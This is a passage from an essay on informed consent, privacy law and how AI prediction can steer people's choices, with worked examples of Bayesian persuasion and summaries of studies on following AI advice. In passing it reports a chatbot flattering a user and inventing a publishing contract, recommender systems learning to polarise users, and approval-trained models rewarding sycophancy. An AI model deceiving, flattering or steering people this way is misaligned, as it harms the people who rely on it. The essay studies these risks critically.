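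His structural objections would apply even to someone who read everything and reasoned perfectly. She would still deal with too many organisations to manage each one separately. She also couldn't judge the harm of a disclosure when she made it, because the harm often comes from combining the disclosed information with other data. For example, she might tell one company her postcode and another what she buys, and years later a third might put the two together. *Can AI be Consentful?* summarises this part of his argument as the difficulty of weighing long-term, cumulative risks against an immediate benefit.

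Prediction makes it much harder to foresee what combined data will reveal. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied the Facebook "likes" of more than 58,000 volunteers. Their model distinguished gay men from straight men with an AUC of 0.88, though fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly connected with being gay. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. That link has probably disappeared since, but neither the volunteers nor anyone writing a privacy notice could have guessed it at the time.

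A surgeon who asks for consent usually knows the main risks and can explain them, but a company that collects data for future models may not yet know what it will be able to infer from the data. It can honestly state its purpose as "improving our services" and leave out the consequences because it doesn't know them either. This is like the case of the honest researcher and the unknown risk C, except that the customer may not know what the company will infer or what it will do with the result.

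Solove doesn't conclude that the law should abandon consent, because banning a use of data also bans it for people who would have wanted it. Our patient, for example, might be glad if a supermarket could warn her of early diabetes. He thinks neither consent nor prohibition alone resolves this dilemma, which his title refers to.

### Scope, time and the autonomy trap

*Can AI be Consentful?*, by Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin, applies similar worries to generative AI and divides them into three problems.

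Pistilli and Trevelin describe a scope problem in which people can agree to the collection and initial use of their data but can't meaningfully agree to everything a model might later produce from it. Their example is a voice actor who records speech for an audiobook narration system. The same model could make his voice endorse a politician or give financial advice. A contract could forbid those uses, so this example is partly about enforcement. The problem is harder to solve for inferences, because people can't forbid a conclusion they don't know anyone could draw.

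The temporality problem is that consent is hard to withdraw once it has been acted on. A patient can withdraw consent before surgery begins, but once a developer has trained a model on someone's data, the data has influenced the model's internal settings. Removing that influence may require retraining the model, which is expensive. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning" methods, one of which divides the training data into portions so that the developer has to retrain only part of the system. But Pistilli and Trevelin point out that such methods are hard to use on large models and don't remove material that the model has already produced. They think developers very likely aren't respecting the GDPR's rights to withdraw consent and to have data deleted. The legal position is less clear than this suggests, because under Article 7 withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.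 France's data protection authority recommends that developers who still have the training data retrain their models periodically to honour requests to exercise these rights, unless this would be disproportionate.

The "autonomy trap" is the risk that consenting now reduces a person's later freedom. Someone who lets a company use her financial history may help to build the system that later refuses her a loan. People validly accept mortgages and jobs that limit what they can do afterwards, so a loss of later freedom can't be enough to make consent defective. But a mortgage contract states the monthly payment and the end date, whereas someone who shares her financial history has no comparable way to find out what she might lose.

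All three problems start with a person who agreed to something. Prediction can also affect people who disclosed nothing.

### What other people's consent reveals

When a few people reveal a fact about themselves, a company can find easily observed traits that go with it and infer the same fact about everyone else who has those traits. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014).

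The American retailer Target used customers' purchases to predict pregnancy. According to Charles Duhigg's 2012 report in the *New York Times*, its analysts studied what women bought after telling the company they were pregnant by joining its baby-shower registry. The analysts found about 25 products that together could predict pregnancy in other customers. As Pistilli and Trevelin recount, these included unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls. In a well-known anecdote, a father complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter advertisements for baby products, and later found out that she was pregnant. We can't judge the model's accuracy from this story, because customers who got the same advertisements but weren't pregnant had no reason to report them to the press.

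Suppose 1,000 of an app's 100,000 users tell the company that they have a certain illness, and agree that it may use this information to develop its services. The company trains a model to recognise people whose activity resembles theirs, and runs it on the other 99,000 users, 4% of whom have the illness. The model flags 80% of the people who have the illness (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of those who don't (its specificity).

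| | Have the illness | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,168 | 4,752 | 7,920 |
| Not flagged | 792 | 90,288 | 91,080 |
| Total | 3,960 | 95,040 | 99,000 |

The company now has a list of 7,920 people, none of whom told it anything about their health or agreed to the screening. The list correctly reveals that 3,168 of them have the illness. The other 4,752 (60%) don't have it, though an advertiser or insurer who bought the list might treat them as if they did. The model is still far better than guessing, since a flagged person is ten times as likely to be ill as the average user.

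Keeping quiet about their health didn't protect the 99,000 users. If one of the 1,000 withdrew, the model trained on the remaining 999 would be almost identical. The model depends on the disclosures as a group, but the law requires each person's consent separately, and nobody asks the 1,000 to consider what their answers will reveal about strangers.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2021) proposes the term "predictive privacy" for what the flagged users lose. He says a company violates a person's predictive privacy if it uses data about many other people to predict sensitive information about her, without her knowledge or against her will, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect someone's wellbeing or freedom. The prediction need not be correct, which seems right, because a healthy person whom an employer rejects over a predicted illness has as much to complain about as a sick one.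 Her case fits awkwardly into traditional privacy law, since nobody has revealed a true fact about her.

But medicine depends on inference from other people's data, so it would be a mistake to object to all of it. The surgeon's system had to learn from earlier patients to estimate our patient's risk at 9%, and that estimate may save her from a bad decision. If a doctor used the app's list to offer free tests, most of the 3,168 would probably be grateful, and the 4,752 would lose an afternoon. The company's list is objectionable because the people on it don't know about it and others can use it against them.

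The GDPR gives the 99,000 some protection. The flags are information about identifiable people and probably count as health data, even though most are wrong. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court of Justice held that an online order for medicine sold only in pharmacies is health data, even though the customer may be buying it for someone else. By that reasoning, consent from the 1,000 would not be enough, and the company would also need explicit consent from the 99,000, or some other exception, before it screened them.

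The protection is weaker in practice. A user can't complain about a flag she doesn't know about, and she is unlikely to ask for a copy of it. In later work, Mühlhoff also argues that data protection law concentrates on information about individuals and leaves trained models largely unregulated. If the company sells the model without the training data, the buyer can apply it to different people. Each buyer needs its own legal basis, but regulators would have to discover each use separately.

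### When a prediction becomes a decision

Article 22 regulates what organisations do with some predictions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A bank that lets software reject loan applications is the standard example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. If the organisation relies on the contract or on her consent, she can still ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the result.

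Automated decisions that use health data face a stricter rule. They need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, so a contract isn't enough.

It was long unclear whether Article 22 covers a company that only calculates a score and leaves the decision to someone else. The Court of Justice answered this question in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after getting a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had used that data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but claimed the details were a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

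The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also worried that people would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because Article 22 would then not apply to SCHUFA, and the bank usually couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

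This reasoning could apply to a hospital. Suppose our patient's hospital refuses the operation to anyone whose predicted risk is above 8%, and her surgeon passes on the refusal. His signature wouldn't make it a human decision in any useful sense. If the surgeon considers her predicted risk of 9%, explains it and leaves the choice to her, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. Many real cases will lie between these two, with a surgeon who could overrule the system but hardly ever does. The court in *SCHUFA* didn't say how often he would have to overrule it for Article 22 not to apply.

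The court considered what people can learn about such a score in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit too poor. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. A complex formula isn't enough, because she couldn't understand it. It may be acceptable to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the scoring company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

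Our patient could learn from an explanation of this kind that her predicted risk would have been 4% if her kidney results had been normal. That is far more useful than a page of equations, but it only describes how the model's output depends on its inputs. It doesn't show that treating her kidneys would lower her actual risk to 4%, just as the low death rate among asthmatics with pneumonia didn't show that asthma protected them.

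The right to an explanation normally helps a loan applicant after the decision, but she gives explicit consent beforehand, when she knows that software will decide but not what it will decide. This may be reasonable if she can choose a human assessor who isn't much slower or more expensive. If every lender in town uses the same score and offers no alternative, she can refuse only by going without a loan, and it is hard to call her consent freely given.

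### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to several of these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part on the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), but the part that would amend the GDPR is not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

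The Council can't negotiate a final text until the European Parliament settles its own position. In October, Parliament was expected to do so in February 2027, but *Digital Omnibus*, published on 7 December by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's negotiations have paused because the largest party group is divided. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that EU leaders had wanted to finish all pending packages of this kind by the end of 2026. They will almost certainly miss that target for the GDPR.

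The Council's text would make consent less important in AI development. It states that organisations may rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop or operate an AI system. KIberblick notes that many developers already do this, although the legality of the practice is disputed. Organisations would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who could object. But people can object only to uses they know about, so this right has much the same weakness as consent.

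The text is stricter about health data and other sensitive categories. It would allow such data in training material only if they were there incidentally, and a company that found them would have to delete them or, if that wasn't feasible, keep them out of the system's outputs. The company in the worked example couldn't use this exception, because it deliberately collected 1,000 people's diagnoses.

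The Commission also wanted to make automated decisions easier to use. Under its version of Article 22, a company could call such a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, describes the proposal as a move away from the present general ban. The Council's first compromise text dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Parliament could still bring it back, but for now Article 22 and the two rulings on credit scores remain the law.

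The Commission had proposed letting people set their preferences for cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, once in the browser. Websites would have had to obey those settings, and the browser would have acted as a consent intermediary by answering requests for the user. The Council rejected this and would instead exempt more uses of cookies from consent, such as a website's anonymous count of its own visitors, and require pop-ups to let people refuse with one click. After a refusal, a site couldn't ask again for the same purpose for four months. These changes would reduce the number of requests and undo some of the effect that Nouwens and colleagues measured, but they wouldn't help people foresee what a company might infer from the data they agreed to share.

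### When she makes the decision herself

Article 22 is about decisions that organisations make about people, so it fits badly when an organisation uses predictions to influence a decision that the person makes herself. If our patient's surgeon opens with the 91% chance of avoiding complications because a system predicts that she will then say yes, she is still the one who agrees to the operation.

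In guidance adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities thought that targeted advertising usually doesn't affect people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. They made an exception for some cases, such as advertising that exploits a vulnerability the company knows about. For example, a company might show someone advertisements for high-interest loans because they show signs of financial trouble.

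The rest of the GDPR still covers the prediction. The organisation needs a legal basis for it, and if the purpose is direct marketing, the person can object and the organisation must stop. But a company's privacy notice may say only that it uses data "to personalise your experience". A customer could understand and agree to that without realising that the company will choose each message by how likely it is to make her say yes.

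## How a recommendation becomes steering

A company that can predict how people will respond to information can win far more agreement without lying, just by deciding who hears what. This can work even on people who reason perfectly and know what the company is doing.

### Agreement without a lie

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. He must report the results of his investigation honestly, but he can choose how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. If he chooses well, the judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

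The same arithmetic applies to a hospital. Suppose an operation helps 30% of patients with a certain condition, and a system can identify which ones. Each patient will consent only if she has at least a 50% chance of benefiting. If the hospital tells 1,000 patients nothing about their own cases, they all refuse, because 30% is too low. If it tells each patient whether the operation would help her, 300 consent and all of them benefit.

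Now suppose the hospital is paid per operation and wants more consent. It sets the system to display "recommended" to the 300 patients who would benefit and to three-sevenths of the other 700, which adds another 300. It also publishes this rule. A patient who sees "recommended" can work out her chances with Bayes's theorem:

P(benefit | recommended) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A patient who sees "recommended" has a 50% chance of benefiting, which is just enough for her to consent. (If she hesitates at exactly 50%, the hospital can recommend the operation to slightly fewer people.) The remaining 400 patients see "not recommended" and rightly refuse, since none of them would benefit. Consent has doubled to 60%, and half of those who consent gain nothing, even though every patient knew the rule and reasoned correctly.

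| What 1,000 patients see | Consent | Benefit | Consent without benefiting | Net gain to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about their own case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the operation would help them | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| "Recommended" for 600 of them | 600 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| "Recommended" for all of them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the patients' own threshold. Someone who accepts an operation only if it has at least a 50% chance of helping thinks a useless operation is as bad as a helpful one is good, so 300 of each cancel out. Under the hospital's rule, patients as a group are no better off than if the system didn't exist, and the hospital gets all the value of the system's predictions.

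The hospital can't do even better by recommending the operation to everyone. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) explains in the prosecutor example, a rational person will ignore a recommendation they know is always the same. Our patients would go back to the 30% and refuse.

In general, if a share *p* of patients would benefit and each consents only if the chance of benefiting is at least *t*, the hospital can get at most *p*/*t* of them to consent. That is 60% here, but it would be 75% if patients accepted a 40% chance and 50% if they insisted on 60%. To reach that maximum, the hospital needs to know *t*. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out that the standard theory assumes the persuader knows exactly what the other person values, which is often unrealistic.

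Predicting how patients will respond could make it less unrealistic. Suppose half the patients will consent only if the operation has at least a 40% chance of helping them, half require 60%, and the hospital can't tell them apart. To get the most consent, it recommends the operation by a rule that satisfies the cautious half, and 50% of all patients consent. If a system can predict each patient's threshold, the hospital can use a different rule for each group, and consent rises to 62.5%. The 30% of patients who would benefit were already consenting, so the share of all patients who consent to an operation that won't help them rises from 20% to 32.5%.

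This hospital is withholding a material fact, because it knows whether the operation would help each patient and doesn't tell her. Under *Montgomery*, she would probably have a good claim. But the prosecutor withholds nothing, because he doesn't know who is guilty when he chooses what to investigate. A hospital could copy him through its choice of test. Suppose it can buy either a precise test or one that is positive for everyone who would benefit and for three-sevenths of the rest. It buys the second, and tells each patient her result and how often positive results are wrong. It has then disclosed everything it knows, and 600 patients still consent. Since the law mostly leaves the choice of tests to clinical judgement, the 300 who gained nothing might have no legal claim.

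Real patients rarely know the rule behind a recommendation, and many would take "recommended" to mean "this will help you". A hospital could then recommend the operation to far more than 600 people. But real systems can't tell exactly who will benefit, and patients can ask a second doctor.

### Options, timing and second attempts

A system can also influence a patient's answer without changing her estimate of her chances. It can predict which list of treatments will make the operation look moderate, perhaps one that includes a more drastic operation almost nobody chooses, and show her that list. It can put physiotherapy at the bottom. It can send the request for consent on a morning when her pain is bad, if patients like her tend to say yes then.

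Shops and charities have long used such methods, mostly in the same way for everyone. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level is using a "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that predictably affects what people choose without removing any options. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017) coined the term *Hypernudge* for nudges based on large amounts of data. These shape the information around a decision to steer people's attention and choices in directions the designer prefers. Unlike the canteen's fixed display, a system can give each person a different nudge and replace it if it doesn't work.

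Repeated attempts can persuade many more patients than a single attempt. Suppose each new message persuades 10% of the patients who have refused so far. After ten messages, 65% of all the patients would have agreed (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In reality, later messages would probably work less well because the remaining patients are the hardest to persuade, although a system that learns from each refusal could make up some of the difference.

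The system sends another message after each "no" and stops once it gets a "yes". A hospital that gets a yes on the tenth attempt learns less about what the patient wants than a surgeon who asks once and accepts the answer, though their records may look the same.

### Changing what people want

So far, the patient's preferences have stayed fixed. A system can also get her to agree by changing them, so that she comes to want what it offers.

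Recommender systems, the software that chooses the next song or video, could steer people's preferences without anyone planning it. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin describes how in *Predicting and Preferring*. The system predicts that someone will like a kind of content and shows her more of it. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so she comes to like it a little more, and the prediction seems more accurate than it was when the system made it.

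*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this loop. The recommender in the model treats users' tastes as fixed, but those tastes gradually shift towards whatever it suggests. In some conditions it still learns what the population likes. But if it mostly repeats what has worked and rarely tries anything else, users can split into groups with increasingly narrow tastes.

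A recommender that learns by trial and error can also learn to change people, if doing so increases its reward. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes an earlier simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple learning program got more clicks by polarising its users' politics, without having been instructed to polarise them. This simulation and the mathematical model both assume that recommendations change people's preferences, so they show what would follow from that assumption, not how large the effect is in real life. Carroll and colleagues have worked on measuring such shifts.

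### Making a forecast come true

A forecaster can correct a wrong prediction by revising it or by changing the world to match it. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that affect what they predict. In Sharadin's example, a hedge fund's model predicts that a share price will fall. The fund publicly bets against the share, other investors lose confidence, and the price falls.

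Suppose a system predicts that our patient will refuse her operation. Her surgeon is busy, so he spends five minutes with her instead of twenty, and the clinic doesn't reserve an operating slot for her. Nobody is trying to steer her, but she senses that nobody expects her to go ahead, and she declines. The hospital counts this as a correct prediction, although she might have agreed if the surgeon had spent twenty minutes with her and the clinic had reserved a slot.

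Sharadin argues that training a model to be accurate doesn't favor predicting what people want over changing what they want to match the prediction. He imagines a hospital whose model, Happy Patient, predicts that a man wants radiation. The man says he wants surgery, so the doctor offers him gruesome pictures of surgical accidents to protect the model's accuracy score. No decent doctor would do this, but Sharadin thinks we can't yet rule out that a model's own predictions will change patients' preferences in a similar way.

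This danger arises if developers repeatedly retrain a model on the reactions of patients who have seen its predictions, or keep whichever version scores best in use. A model trained once on old records gets no feedback about how its predictions affect patients, so it can't learn to exploit those effects. Sharadin writes about tools for patients who can't speak for themselves, but the danger seems greater for patients who are awake, because they can hear the prediction and respond to it.

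### When influence defeats voluntariness

Consent has to be free from manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence. A manipulator exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, without that person realising what is influencing them. Other accounts focus on reasoning. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The difference also matters in law, because the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems.

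The two accounts agree about some cases. When the surgeon opens with the 91% figure to win the patient over, his reason is hidden from her, and the figure influences her through a quirk of psychology. Giving her both figures reduces the problem under both accounts.

The two accounts disagree about pressure that everyone can see. Suppose a nurse phones for the fifth time and says the whole team will be terribly disappointed if the patient cancels. The patient knows what the nurse is doing, but feels guilty and gives in. This isn't manipulation on the first account, because nothing was hidden, but it may well be on the second.

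Neither account gives grounds to condemn the hospital with the published recommendation rule, because its patients know about the influence, and that influence works only because they reason correctly. If the hospital is hiding what it knows about each patient, its fault is failing to disclose it. If it has openly chosen an imprecise test, the patients' consent may well be valid, and the complaint is that the hospital owed them a better test.

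The case is harder when a system learns that our patient responds to good evidence and shows her only accurate studies that favour surgery. Her reasoning is fully engaged, and being moved by evidence isn't a weakness. But the system would have sent her stories if she had preferred them, and it would have left out the studies if they had made her hesitate.

It helps to ask what the system would have done if her values had favored the other option. Suppose 60 of 100 patients would consent after a balanced consultation, and a system that steers patients toward surgery gets 95 to consent. Thirty-five of them consented only because of the steering, and it is hard to see their decision as their own. The other 60 would have consented anyway, so their consent may still be valid, just as Dougherty allows that an undisclosed risk needn't invalidate the consent of someone who would have accepted it.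 But the hospital can't tell the two groups apart, and the first makes up more than a third of those who consented, so it shouldn't rely on the consent of any one of the 95.

This test doesn't give a precise threshold. A surgeon's warm manner also leads some patients to agree when they would otherwise refuse, and nobody thinks surgeons must be cold. But the test does explain why aiming for a fixed outcome matters more than any single message. A surgeon who is willing to accept a refusal will sometimes influence his patients, but he has no reason to keep searching for whatever would change their minds.

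### Opting, converting and drifting

People can also end up in a new situation without quite deciding to. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) analyzes this using the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's work on big decisions, which change a person, can't easily be undone and leave her aware of the life she didn't choose. Someone who *opts* faces such a decision and makes it her own. Someone who *converts*, as Ji uses the term, is pushed into new values in a way that overrides her agency. Someone who *drifts* enters a new life through inertia, circumstance or the momentum of a procedure.

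These categories describe how a person came to lead her life, not how well it turned out. She may have drifted into a life that suits her or opted for one that is painful.

Ji argues that AI can produce an "illusion of opting", in which a person appears to choose while converting or drifting. For example, a system ranks career paths or assesses what a family needs, and people accept the result or don't appeal. They appear to have decided, but the system had already determined which futures seemed realistic or responsible. Offering more options doesn't necessarily help, because the system may have shaped how they all look.

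Ji's examples don't clearly separate steering from more familiar problems. In one, a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry spent months talking to a chatbot. It praised his poems, then invented a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and sent him to a meeting that didn't exist. That is ordinary deception, even if no human intended it. In the other, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to. Bad luck or a poor forecast would explain that just as well.

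Drifting is still a useful idea for consent because neither account of manipulation covers it. Suppose the hospital's system books our patient's blood tests, then a provisional date for the operation, then a talk with the anaesthetist. Each step is sensible and easy to cancel, and the system has hidden nothing. Yet she may sign the form on the morning of the operation without ever having asked herself whether she wants it. The form records that she didn't object, but consent is supposed to mean more than that. The surgeon could prevent this by asking her early on whether she wants the operation, before cancelling feels like letting people down.

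### Giving up a dollar to a prediction

A prediction may affect people even if nobody tells them what it is. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four online studies with 1,305 people. They used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The prediction is already fixed when she chooses, so taking both boxes always earns her $1 more than taking Box B alone.

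In the first study, 41% of people left the dollar behind when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were 42–45% with the AI and about 15% with a random process. Pooling the two studies' 801 participants, Naito and Shirado found that the AI multiplied the odds of leaving the dollar behind, rather than the share of people who did so, by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

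Some philosophers think that leaving the dollar is rational, because the choice is evidence of what a good predictor has already put in Box B. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, someone reasoning this way expects 3*q* dollars from taking Box B alone and 4 − 3*q* from taking both, so leaving the dollar pays only if *q* is above two-thirds. Participants in the second study guessed on average that the AI was right about 62% of the time. Some presumably guessed higher, but those who left the dollar didn't trust the AI's accuracy significantly more than those who took it.

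None of the studies actually used an AI prediction. In the last one, 201 people played five rounds and saw a supposed prediction after each. Half always saw "one box" and the other half always saw "both". In the "both" group, the prediction was wrong every time someone left the dollar, yet 31% still left it in the final round, twice the share in the random condition of the second study. Across both groups, the accuracy of the fixed predictions rose from 51% to 59% as people changed their behaviour. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the AI was learning about the participants.

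Predictions by humans can have the same effect. In the third study, which used everyday stories such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice in 11% of cases with no prediction, 27% with an AI's prediction and 37% with a human expert's. A surgeon who tells our patient "I expect you'll say yes" may therefore affect her more than a computer would. Still, the choices in these studies involved a few dollars or imaginary situations, in a puzzle designed so that the prediction mattered. The studies show that believing in a predictor can change how people reason, but not how often this would change a decision about surgery.

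### What people do with AI's advice

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to look for harmful influence in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The classifiers checked for three dangers: that the conversation could give the user false beliefs, that she was handing over her moral judgements, and that she was handing over decisions and actions that ought to express her values. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The most common was a severe potential for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million conversations a day.

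Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software. In some of these cases, users asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

These figures measure only the potential for harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had actually adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had taken actions inconsistent with their values. Both are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, but the company has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

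The study found little sign that Claude was steering users toward an outcome of its own. Users mostly asked for verdicts and scripts, and Claude supplied them. But a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated suggests how steering could develop. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of approving ratings than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A developer who trained a model only to win approval could therefore reward these patterns unintentionally. In a test with artificial prompts, the company's standard model for scoring answers neither encouraged nor discouraged these patterns much.

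For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed its advice. In the control group, 59.5% said the same, which suggests that people readily report taking tips of any kind. More than 60% reported following advice even when the stakes were high.

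People who got personal advice felt slightly worse straight after the conversation than those who had talked about hobbies, but there was no difference at the follow-up. So the advice changed what many people did, or at least what they said they did, without making them measurably happier. The trial tested a single conversation with a 2024 model, so it is weak evidence about the effects of months of advice from a current one. Purpose-built tools may also do better. The review *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* found mixed results overall but somewhat more consistent benefits for short-term changes in health behaviour.

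*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Giving the chatbot personal details slightly raised the share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Several changes in how participants saw and treated the chatbot came mainly from repeated use, whether or not it had their personal details. The paper also cites a study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personalising the arguments mattered less than the model's size, its training and the rhetorical strategy it used. These findings suggest that tailoring isn't yet very powerful, so a hospital that wanted to steer patients today might gain more from a generally persuasive model than from detailed predictions about each of them.

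Repeated use may also change whom people ask next. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views, challenged them or stayed neutral, and the fourth used no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people with the affirming chatbot became more inclined to go to it instead of friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But the effects were small, and these people spent no less time with others. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which includes a 28-day trial, also reports that using AI for emotional support shifts people's preferences towards it, even if they hadn't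 chosen to use it.

In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the affirming chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. A patient's friends are among the few people likely to notice that she has changed her mind for no good reason. If she turns to an affirming chatbot instead of asking them, it can steer her without having to argue against their advice.

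None of these trials shows that anyone was steered. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that measuring whether people accept advice isn't enough to assess their agency. Researchers would also need to know whether people understood the purpose of the advice, considered real alternatives and could decline or revise it. These statistics don't distinguish people who followed good advice after thinking it over from people who gave in.

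### When it is reasonable to defer

A natural reply is that all advice influences people, so if influence alone invalidated consent, any advice would. Friends choose a good time to raise a subject, and good doctors adapt their words to the patient. A surgeon who didn't consider how his patient would react would often explain things badly. Predicting her response can even help her understand, for example if a system warns him that she is likely to misread a percentage and would do better with a diagram.

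This reply is right about influence in general, but it doesn't cover every use of the same prediction. The surgeon with the diagram uses the prediction to explain the facts to his patient, and he has succeeded if she understands them and refuses. A hospital that is steering her counts the same conversation as a failure.

People can also have good reasons to defer to a system without checking its reasoning. Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only if it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect her values. On their account, a driver who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't lost any power that matters. Similarly, a patient who knows that a system predicts complications far better than she can is sensible to accept its estimate. If she relied on her own guess instead, she would be more independent but worse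 informed, and her decision would probably serve her aims less well.

However, a system's accuracy alone doesn't make it reasonable to follow a recommendation based on its forecasts. Two hospitals could use the same system to decide which patients to recommend an operation to. If one recommends it only to the 300 patients it would help, they do well to follow the recommendation, even if they have no idea how the system works. If the other recommends it to 600, following the recommendation gains them nothing on average. To tell which kind of hospital she is in, a patient needs to know its rule for recommending, or how many of the people who followed the recommendation were better off, because the system is equally accurate at both.

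## Does predicting better give a right to decide?

In the *Republic*, Plato argues that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern, just as a sick man has to go to a physician. A character in his *Laws* mocks doctors who explain things, because the patient "does not want to be made a doctor, but to get well". Most people now reject both Plato's politics and his medical ethics, as the philosopher Nir Eyal notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent, but the medical ethics are harder to argue against.

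Defenders of democracy can cite the Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they make their mistakes independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. With eleven voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But when a patient disagrees with eleven doctors, the theorem supports the doctors. Accurate software makes her position look weaker still, although eleven copies of one system would hardly count as eleven voters, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

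Suppose our patient has heard about the 9% risk, has capacity and refuses the operation. The system predicts that she would later be glad she had it. Whether her refusal should still be final depends on why doctors need her consent.

### Consent as protection

Eyal's entry lists seven reasons for requiring consent: protection, autonomy, preventing abuse, trust, self-ownership, non-domination and personal integrity. Of these, protection is the reason most weakened when a system predicts the consequences better than the people affected.

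On this account, consent protects patients from careless or overconfident doctors, and research participants from scientists who care too much about their careers. Bioethicists who defend this view usually follow John Stuart Mill in arguing that a patient is normally the best judge of her own good and cares about it far more than her doctor does.

Whether a patient is the best judge of what is good for her is a factual question, and the answer can change. Suppose 100 patients disagree with a system about whether an operation would be good for them, and the system is right about 80 of them. If the stakes are the same for everyone and the only reason to require consent is to protect patients, the hospital should overrule all 100, because 80 would gain and 20 would lose.

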